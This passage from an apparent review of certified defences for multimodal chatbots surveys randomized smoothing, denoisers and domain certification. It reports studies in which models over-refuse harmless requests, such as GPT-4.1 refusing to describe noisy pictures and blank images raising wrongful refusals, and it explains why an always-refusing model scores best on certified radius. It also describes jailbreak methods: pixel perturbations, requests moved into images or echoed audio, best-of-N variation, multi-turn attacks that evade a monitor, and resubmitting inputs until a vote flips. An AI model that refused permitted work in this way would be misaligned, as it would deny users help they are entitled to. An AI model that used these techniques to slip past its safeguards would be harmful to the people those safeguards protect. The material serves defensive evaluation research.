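Tolerating random noise didn't protect the retrained models from changes computed to attack them. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most 32/255 raised the share of toxic responses to 70.6% for the retrained InternVL2. Wang and colleagues therefore put DiffPure, the purifier that Qi and colleagues had tested, in front of the retrained models and called the combination DiffPure-VLM.

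They had noticed something odd about DiffPure. On the original MiniGPT-4, light cleaning left 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5% of outputs toxic after attacks of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255. The strength of the attack no longer mattered, but the rate stayed well above the 34.8% for an innocent picture. It was almost exactly the rate for an innocent picture with Gaussian noise. The purifier had apparently removed the attacker's pattern and left a residue that acted like ordinary noise, which the retrained models can handle:

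| Retrained model | Innocent picture | Attacked picture | Attacked, then lightly cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

These results come from single passes without a certificate, and an attacker who plans for a purifier can succeed more often. They are useful for certification because they show that a few hours of training can remove much of the damage noise does. But Wang and colleagues trained on noise of at most 0.15, and the larger certificates would require a model to tolerate several times as much.

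Models that match medical images with descriptions need similar preparation because they lose accuracy under Gaussian noise. An earlier method, PromptSmooth, adjusted only the text prompts and worked poorly when the noise was heavy. *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, 2025) introduces PromptSmooth++, which leaves the original weights unchanged. It either learns small additions to the image and text inputs from a few labelled examples, or fits a small add-on to the image encoder without labels while the system is in use. The paper reports higher certified accuracy with little loss on clean images.

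Fitting a model while it is in use can invalidate the ordinary certificate, because the theorem assumes that the attacker changes the picture but not the function h. If the system adapts separately to each noisy copy, the adaptation is part of h and the certificate still applies. If it fits one add-on to many copies of the same picture, an attacked picture produces a different add-on and so a different h, and the certificate no longer applies.

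### Cleaning the picture first

The other remedy leaves the model unchanged and removes the noise from the picture before the model receives it. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a denoising network and placed it in front of an existing classifier. The certificate remains valid with this addition. The method let them certify a commercial image service without access to its weights, though the certified accuracy there was lower than Cohen and colleagues had achieved by training a classifier on noise.

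Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures by removing noise in many steps. Each step expects a particular amount of noise, set by a number α between 0 and 1. The defender picks the step where

σ² = (1 − α)/α,

with σ measured on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, and multiplies the noisy copy by √α. The result is just the kind of input that the diffusion model learned to clean at that step, so one pass is enough.

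Their classifier labelled 88.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly without noise. With smoothing, its accuracy on unattacked photographs was 82.8% in the version with the best certificates for small changes, 77.1% in the next version and 60.0% in the version for the largest changes. Certified accuracy, the share of photographs that a system both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius, fell from 71.1% at the smallest radius in their comparison to 13.1% at the largest.

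Later methods have reduced this cost. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train a single network to produce similar internal features for a picture at neighbouring noise levels, then teach it the labels. It needs no separate denoiser and certifies a photograph faster. Their comparison gives these certified accuracies on ImageNet:

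| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise | 67.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
| Training on attacked noisy pictures (2019) | 67.0% | 56.0% | 43.0% | 37.0% | 27.0% |
| Custom denoiser (2020) | 60.0% | 33.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022), rerun | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Lei and colleagues' largest network (2025) | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

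The rerun of the 2022 method used a weaker classifier than the original, which explains at least part of the gap between 61.0% and 71.1%. The diffusion denoiser was strongest at small radii, while the 2019 training method did better at radii of 1.0 and above. Heavier noise obscures more of the image, so a denoiser has to reconstruct more of it.

Each row of this table combines results from more than one system. Even with 100,000 copies, systems with noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5 cannot reach a radius of 2.0, so the last column must come from systems with noise of 1.0. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures is lower than the first column shows. An operator has to choose one noise level and accept both its radius and its accuracy.

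*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to tolerate the denoiser's mistakes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much larger gain for changes measured by the sum of their absolute sizes (the ℓ1 norm). With uniform noise on CIFAR-10, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. But it calculates how noise affects the output by treating the network as locally linear, an approximation the ordinary certificate doesn't need. Nirala and colleagues tried a different shortcut, fitting a bell curve to a model's features instead of sampling them, and sometimes got radii slightly larger than the properly certified ones.

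Classification may also understate the cost, since a classifier can lose a lot of detail and still name the main object. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, ran clean pictures through a diffusion denoiser and then used DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, for four tasks. With the largest version of DINOv2, the results were:

| Task | Clean picture | Light noise, then cleaning | Heavy noise, then cleaning |
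|---|---|---|---|
| Naming what is in the picture | 97.5% | 98.0% | 83.5% |
| Outlining each object | 76.9 | 77.0 | 63.2 |
| Finding pictures of the same building | 88.9 | 88.6 | 66.5 |
| Error in judging distance (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Light noise had almost no effect, but heavy noise raised the distance error by 57%. The error rose about as much with smaller versions of DINOv2, so a larger encoder didn't solve the problem. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat from the picture. If it erases a dangerous object in the same way, a chatbot can't describe the object or refuse a request because of it.

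### Reading text and other fine detail

Noise should reduce accuracy most when the answer depends on a few small marks, such as a digit on a receipt. The results by skill in Wang and colleagues' test partly support this. With noise of 0.1, InternVL2's score fell from 65.4 to 53.5 on sums and from 69.7 to 61.1 on questions about position, but only from 71.9 to 66.8 on reading text. MiniGPT-4's reading score, which was very low without noise, rose slightly.

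In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) compared 18 kinds of distortion on 100 questions that require reading text in a picture and reasoning about it. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and several versions of Qwen3-VL, and adjusted the distortions so that each changed the picture's appearance by a similar amount. Gaussian noise reduced accuracy by 12% of its original value on average. Defocus blur reduced it by 27%, glass blur by 45% and pixelation by 46%.

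Noise was therefore one of the milder distortions, perhaps because scattered speckles obscure a letter's shape less than smearing does. A denoiser that leaves letters slightly blurred could therefore harm reading more than the noise it removed. Another remedy, shrinking a picture before smoothing, enlarges the certified change per pixel but is close to pixelation. The 12% loss is only a rough lower estimate of the loss from certification, because Cheng and colleagues kept every distortion fairly mild and noise of 0.5 is strong.

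Speech tolerates less noise because the noise distorts the request itself. In tests by Djanibekov and colleagues, loud noise made Qwen2-Audio's transcripts much worse.

### The model that always refuses

Noise causes none of these problems for a model that refuses every request, and such a model would rank best by certified radius alone. Its refusal probability is 1 at every noise level, so on every harmful request it gets the largest radius that the number of noisy copies allows, and more noise increases that radius.

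Image classifiers can't score well by giving every picture the same label, because the test set contains pictures that need different labels. A classifier that did this on ImageNet would have a certified accuracy of about 0.1%. The score also falls if noise pushes every picture into one label. A test made up only of harmful requests lacks this check, because refusal is the correct answer to every item.

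Seferis and colleagues label responses only as harmful or harmless, which makes it easy to miss that a model has stopped helping. If someone asks for a cake recipe, both the recipe and a refusal count as harmless, so even a test on ordinary requests wouldn't reveal the problem. An operator needs another label to distinguish useful answers from refusals and confused replies.

Noise may make some models refuse too many harmless requests. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 chatbots to describe pictures containing harmful instructions as text. Describing such a picture is harmless, but GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the time when the background was plain and 82% when it was noisy. Ren and colleagues suspect that its safety training had taught it to treat noise as a warning sign. The behavior of the GPT-5 and Gemini models changed much less across the different alterations to the pictures.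 The noise was behind legible text, whereas smoothing adds noise to the whole picture, so the result only hints at what smoothing would do. A brief search found no study that measures how often a smoothed chatbot refuses harmless requests.

The best evidence that refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests matter comes from tests with blank images. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and to 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image clearly made models stricter in 10 settings and more permissive in 7. In all 14 settings where refusal rates for both kinds of request clearly changed, the two rates moved in the same direction.

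For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the blank image raised refusals of harmful requests from 96.9% to 98.5%. Someone who tested only those would report a small improvement in safety. But refusals of harmless requests jumped from 50.3% to 77.6%. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues borrow a measure from the study of human perception. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, the measure of how well it tells them apart is

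d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F).

For this model, d′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.4. It refused more harmful requests while becoming worse at recognising which requests were harmful.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that five of ten models refused more than 90% of openly harmful requests under every image condition, and that using a blank image, a harmful image or no image made hardly any difference. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a model that already refuses nearly every harmful request has little room to change. The shift is easier to detect on requests near the model's threshold for refusing, which include many harmless ones.

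Neither study added noise. But very heavy noise leaves little content in a picture, so a smoothed model could well shift in a similar way, and the direction would depend on the model.

Testing the base model, even on noisy pictures, doesn't show how often the smoothed system will wrongly refuse, because the vote amplifies the majority response. Suppose a fifth of harmless requests draw a refusal on 60% of their noisy copies, and the rest never do. A single noisy pass wrongly refuses 12% of the time, but a vote over 1,000 copies wrongly refuses about 20% of the time. If those requests drew a refusal on 40% of copies instead, a single pass would wrongly refuse 8% of the time and the vote almost never would. With a very low threshold, like the one Delattre and colleagues use, the system refuses a harmless request even when few of its noisy copies draw a refusal.

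The operator therefore has to run the complete system on harmless requests, with the same noise, number of copies and threshold as for the certificates. If 300 harmless requests produce no wrongful refusals, the true rate of wrongful refusals for requests of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence. Running 100 copies of each request would take about 14 minutes at the speed Seferis and colleagues measured for LLaVA.

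## Which attacks and which answers a certificate covers

Each certificate applies to one request with its words fixed, and covers every picture within a distance R of the original picture. Even if a system passes every test on harmless requests and has large certificates on harmful ones, an attacker could still get past it with an input that no certificate covers.

### Attackers without a starting picture

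Researchers who study small changes to inputs usually assume that the attacker is given a picture and must leave it looking the same. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most defences built on this assumption matched no specific security problem. Some attackers can send whatever they like, while others face different limits. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for example, must fool copy-detection software, but their viewers will tolerate cropping and borders. Someone who hides a command for a voice assistant in a television advert needs the advert to sound innocent, but it needn't resemble any particular recording.

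A user who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot is in this last position. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a limit on the size of the change then loses its meaning. For an image classifier, the right answer depends on the picture, so researchers limited the change to keep the right answer the same. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, which isn't an interesting attack. A chatbot should never give certain harmful answers, whatever the input, so any input that produces one is a successful attack, however far it is from anything the operator tested. Rando and colleagues make this argument about text, but it applies equally to pictures and recordings.

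Certifying a refusal for one photograph also doesn't guarantee a refusal for the next one a user uploads, because different pictures are very far apart compared with a certified radius. If two unrelated photographs of 336 by 336 pixels typically differ by 0.3 in each colour value, the distance between them is about 175, or 109 times a radius of 1.6.

The certified radius is useful only when the operator tests a picture before an attacker alters it. Running the certification procedure on every picture as it arrives does little to prevent attacks. If the attacker has already altered the picture enough to win the vote, there is no refusal to certify. If refusals win, the system refuses regardless of the radius.

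That can happen when the attacker and the user are different people. Jain and colleagues distinguish users who try to get past a model's safety training from outsiders who hide instructions in a picture or recording that someone else's model will process. A shop could certify the photographs in its catalogue for a fixed set of questions, and later tampering smaller than R could not change the majority label. But customers' questions are usually harmless, so the label to protect would be "harmless" rather than "refusal". An outsider who can upload a new photograph also has no starting picture for a certificate to cover.

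### Requests in another form

A user can also move the request itself into the picture. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) tested this and other simple transformations on seven models with 1,900 harmful prompts. The transformations need no gradients, and people can still understand the transformed prompts. Two Llama 4 models rarely answered the prompts as typed text, but when parts of the request were in pictures, they answered up to 89% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The highest rates for GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V on these topics were between 17% and 24%.

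Writing ordinary text on an image makes a very large change in the ℓ2 norm. Black letters covering 1% of a white picture of 336 by 336 pixels change about 3,400 colour values from 1 to 0, which gives a norm of 58. The typed words change too, and the certificate holds only if they stay the same.

Sound gives similar results. When the recording had an echo, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 75% of the requests on the same high-risk topics. The audio version of GPT-4o answered 74%, compared with 25% when the synthetic speech was unaltered. For general harmful requests, most of the audio transformations succeeded less than 10% of the time.

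A listener hears the same request when speech has an echo or is played slightly faster, but both changes can be far larger than those the certificate covers. For five seconds of speech with noise 24 dB below it, the certificate covers only changes at least 63 dB below the speech. An echo at half the strength of the speech is only 6 dB below it. Playing the speech slightly faster shifts the samples out of alignment, so the difference between the two waveforms can be about as large as the speech itself.

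Feng and colleagues ran a broader test on ten open audio models, using 100 harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to 7.1% of the requests when a synthetic voice simply read them out, and to 37.6% when the request was part of a story. When features such as the voice, accent, emotion and language were varied, 45.8% of the requests got a harmful answer in at least one version. A filter on the incoming audio reduced the rate for stories to 16.2%, but the rate for varied speech only to 44.1%. The filter also raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 30.7%.

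Newer models resist fixed attacks better, but they can still fail against an attacker who adapts. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed image layouts succeeded on fewer than 15% of harmful requests to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while an attacker who composed and adapted both the picture and the text succeeded on 79%.

Smoothing these inputs as well would help only if the model already refused on most of their noisy copies.

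### Reworded requests

*SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a text defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt, then takes a vote on whether the responses are harmful. Its guarantee is for prompts that end in a string of characters computed to break the model, and it assumes that the attack fails once a certain number of those characters change. A harmful request presented as role-play falls outside this guarantee because it has no such string, and a few misspellings don't change the request's meaning.

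In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 attacks that rely on meaning, mostly from public sources, on six open models. On average, the attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time without a defence and 15.2% with SmoothLLM, using ten copies. The difference is 11 conversations out of 600, which could easily be chance, so the defence appears to have had no effect on average.

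Four of the six models had refused every prompt without a defence, so only the other two could benefit. The rate for Granite 4.1 fell from 56% to 49%, while Phi-4's rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suspect that the random typing errors weakened Phi-4's refusals. That is plausible, but they compared 30 combinations of model and defence, and we would expect about one difference this strong by chance.

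They also tested the defence from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which rewrites each copy while keeping its meaning. Faithful rewriting leaves the role-play in a role-play attack intact. The average success rate was 16.0%.

Smoothing a picture has a firmer basis, because the proof holds for any attack on the picture up to a given size, however the attack works. But a reworded request is a new request with its own refusal probability, and the operator can't certify every possible wording.

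A certificate also covers only one exchange. Pratap and colleagues tested attacks that spread a harmful request over four turns, each of which could look innocent. The attacks succeeded in 42.1% of conversations, even though a monitor checked the conversation after every turn. Against DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single-turn prompts, they succeeded 75.7% of the time. The single-turn and four-turn attacks are too different to compare directly, but the results show that refusing a kind of request when it is made in one turn doesn't guarantee refusing it when it is spread over several.

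### Single passes, votes and repeated tries

Even within the radius, the certificate covers the majority label, not each response. If the system answers from a single noisy copy of the input, a user can keep trying for a harmful answer. If the base model complies on 2% of noisy copies, the probability of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They found that it also affects a smoothed classifier that votes over 100 noisy copies of each picture, which lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the attacker resubmitted the same pictures. Some pictures have only a narrow true majority, so an unlucky draw of the noise can reverse the vote.

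The table shows the effect for a harmful request. A vote fails if fewer than half of its 100 copies lead to a refusal.

| Refusal probability | One noisy pass fails | At least one failure in 100 passes | One vote fails | At least one failure in 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2% | 87% | practically never | practically never |
| 0.70 | 30% | practically certain | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 40% | practically certain | 1.7% | 82% |

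An attacker can use a change smaller than R to bring the refusal probability close to one half, then resubmit the picture until a majority vote comes out against refusal.

The operator can largely prevent this by treating an abstention as a refusal. At an error rate of 0.001, the system would then answer only if at least 66 of the 100 copies led to compliance. With a refusal probability of 0.60, that happens in fewer than one vote in a million. At the edge of the radius, where the refusal probability is 0.5, it happens in about one vote in a thousand, so an attacker who keeps trying could still get through.

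Lucas and colleagues propose using the same noise every time, so that resubmitting a picture never changes the result. When the classifier took a vote over about five or more noisy copies, this made almost no difference to its robustness against white-box attacks. But it lowered the accuracy under attack of DiffPure, a single-pass purifier, from 88% to 67%.

Fixed noise also conflicts with the certificate's confidence statement, which requires that the attacker can't predict the draws. An operator could keep the noise secret by computing it from the picture and a private key, but the attacker could then get a fresh draw by changing one pixel by one step.

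Attackers can also vary the input at random instead of resubmitting it unchanged. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried up to 7,200 random variations of pictures and recordings that contained a harmful request. At least one variation worked for 56% of the picture requests to GPT-4o and about 71% of the spoken requests to its voice version. The success rate kept rising with the number of tries, so regularly that the first 1,000 tries predicted the final rate well.

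However, when Hughes and colleagues sent the successful inputs again, the models gave harmful answers only 25% of the time for pictures and 15% for recordings. An input that works a quarter of the time would almost never produce a majority of harmful answers in 100 responses, so a majority vote would probably have stopped many of these attacks. But the figures are averages. Some inputs may work more than half the time, and an attacker facing a vote would look for those. The variations are also far too large for a certificate to cover, so any protection from voting would come without a guarantee.

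### Choosing the answer to return

Voting produces a label, so a smoothed chatbot also needs a way to choose the reply it gives the user. SmoothLLM returns one of the responses whose label matches the majority, and the method based on rewriting picks one of these at random. Seferis and colleagues point out that their harmful-or-harmless version returns only the label, which is a different kind of output from the chatbot's.

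The operator could return a fixed message whenever the vote is for refusal, and otherwise choose from the noisy responses that agree with the majority. If the operator instead used the vote only to decide whether to answer, then ran the chatbot on the picture without noise to get a better answer, that answer would not have been part of the vote. An attacker could then look for a picture that gets harmless answers on most noisy copies and a harmful one without noise.

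Under SmoothLLM's rule, if the judge labels most of the responses harmful, the system returns one of the harmful ones.

### Blocking harmful answers instead

An operator who already has a judge could withhold every answer the judge labels harmful. This takes one run of the chatbot and one of the judge, while a vote over 100 copies takes 100 of each. It also gives a stronger guarantee about labels than smoothing does, because no input, however different from anything tested, can make the system return an answer that the judge labelled harmful. For a chatbot that only writes text, this is a very strong objection to certified voting.

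Voting could still reduce the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge misses 5% of harmful answers at random, and an attack makes the chatbot comply every time. Blocking the answers it flags lets through 5% of the attempts. A vote over 100 copies, with a fixed refusal whenever "harmful" wins, lets through practically none.

Voting loses its benefit if the attack works on only 30% of noisy copies. Blocking then lets through 1.5% of attempts, while 2.1% of the voting system's answers are harmful if it returns a random answer from those labelled harmless. Voting also doesn't help with the judge's systematic mistakes, because an attacker who finds a style of harmful answer that the judge always misses can get past both systems.

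Using the same judge to test the system would hide this problem. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence whose filter resembles the evaluator's judge can get a nearly perfect score even if it doesn't work on the prompts where the judge fails. The tests should use a different judge or human readers.

Smoothing is more useful when there is no harmful answer to block. A command to open a robot's gripper may be safe or dangerous depending on what the gripper is holding, which the words alone don't show. A certificate can guarantee that small changes to the camera image won't alter the winning command. Smoothing can also make it harder to fool a filter that checks pictures before they reach the chatbot, when there is no answer yet to inspect.

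Certification can also give some assurance from tests done before deployment. The operator could count refusals in advance with a slow, careful judge, then run the chatbot once per request with the same level of noise and no judge. The theorem still limits how far the refusal probability can fall on the tested requests and pictures. Suppose the chatbot refuses on all of 100,000 noisy copies at a noise level of 0.5. After any change of size 0.25, each noisy pass then refuses with probability at least 0.9995, and the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is below 5%. With only 1,000 copies, all refused, the guaranteed probability is 0.975, and the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds could be as high as 92%.

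### A guarantee for every prompt

A different kind of proof avoids the starting-picture problem by limiting the output. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider chatbots that should stay on one subject, such as medicine. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text about that subject. When the main model writes an answer y to a prompt x, the system compares L(y|x), the probability that the main model writes exactly that answer, with G(y), the probability that the guide does. The guide never receives the prompt, so an attacker can't influence G(y) for a given answer.

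The system accepts the answer only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k sets how strict the test is. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines. In any one try, an answer that fails the test has no chance of getting through. An answer that passes has probability L(y|x), which the test has just limited. Allowing for T tries gives, for every prompt x,

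probability of returning y ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

If the guide gives each token of a 20-token answer on a forbidden subject a probability of 0.01, then G(y) is 10^−40. With k = 5 and a single try, no prompt can make the system return that exact answer with probability above about 1.3 × 10^−10. If the guide gave each token a probability of 0.25, as it might for an ordinary medical answer, the bound would exceed 1 and so would not limit how often the system could return the answer.

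Emde and colleagues tested only text, but the proof doesn't depend on what the prompt contains, so it would also hold if the prompt included a picture or a recording, altered by any amount.

However, the bound applies to each exact answer separately. A harmful explanation can be worded in a huge number of ways, and 10 billion wordings with a probability of 10^−10 each could add up to a probability of 1. Emde and colleagues can't add up the bounds for all forbidden answers because there are too many to list. They instead use the largest bound found in a finite set of forbidden examples as their certificate for a whole subject, so the certificate doesn't limit the total probability of a harmful answer.

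The guarantee also reduces usefulness. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the main model answered 73.4% correctly. When Emde and colleagues required every forbidden example to have a bound below 10^−5, the share of questions that were both answered correctly and accepted fell to 66.7%, and at 10^−10 to 47.7%.

The method also needs a narrow subject. A guide for a general-purpose chatbot would have to cover almost everything people ask about, so it would probably give many harmful answers a fairly high probability. Dangerous medical advice may get past a medical guide for the same reason. Because the guide scores answers without the prompt, it can also accept a sentence that is correct for one question but wrong for the one asked. Emde and colleagues say the method is probably better at "shushing" a model than at aligning it.

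### What a narrow proof is worth

Defenders of certified smoothing can accept that it doesn't cover many kinds of attack and still argue that blocking one kind is useful. Rando and colleagues make part of this argument themselves. They describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They also recommend that researchers who want to understand attacks work on narrow, formal problems, because anyone who can't solve those has little hope of solving the broader ones.

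How much a certificate helps an operator depends on how easy it is to attack the model in ways the certificate doesn't cover. If an attacker can already get most answers by composing a new picture and prompt, they don't need to compute a small change to the pixels, so a certificate would hardly slow them down. But some models are much harder to persuade with words. Four of the six that Pratap and colleagues tested refused all 100 single-turn attacks without any defence. If a model like that accepts pictures, altering the pixels might be one of the easier ways left to attack it, and a certificate would help more.
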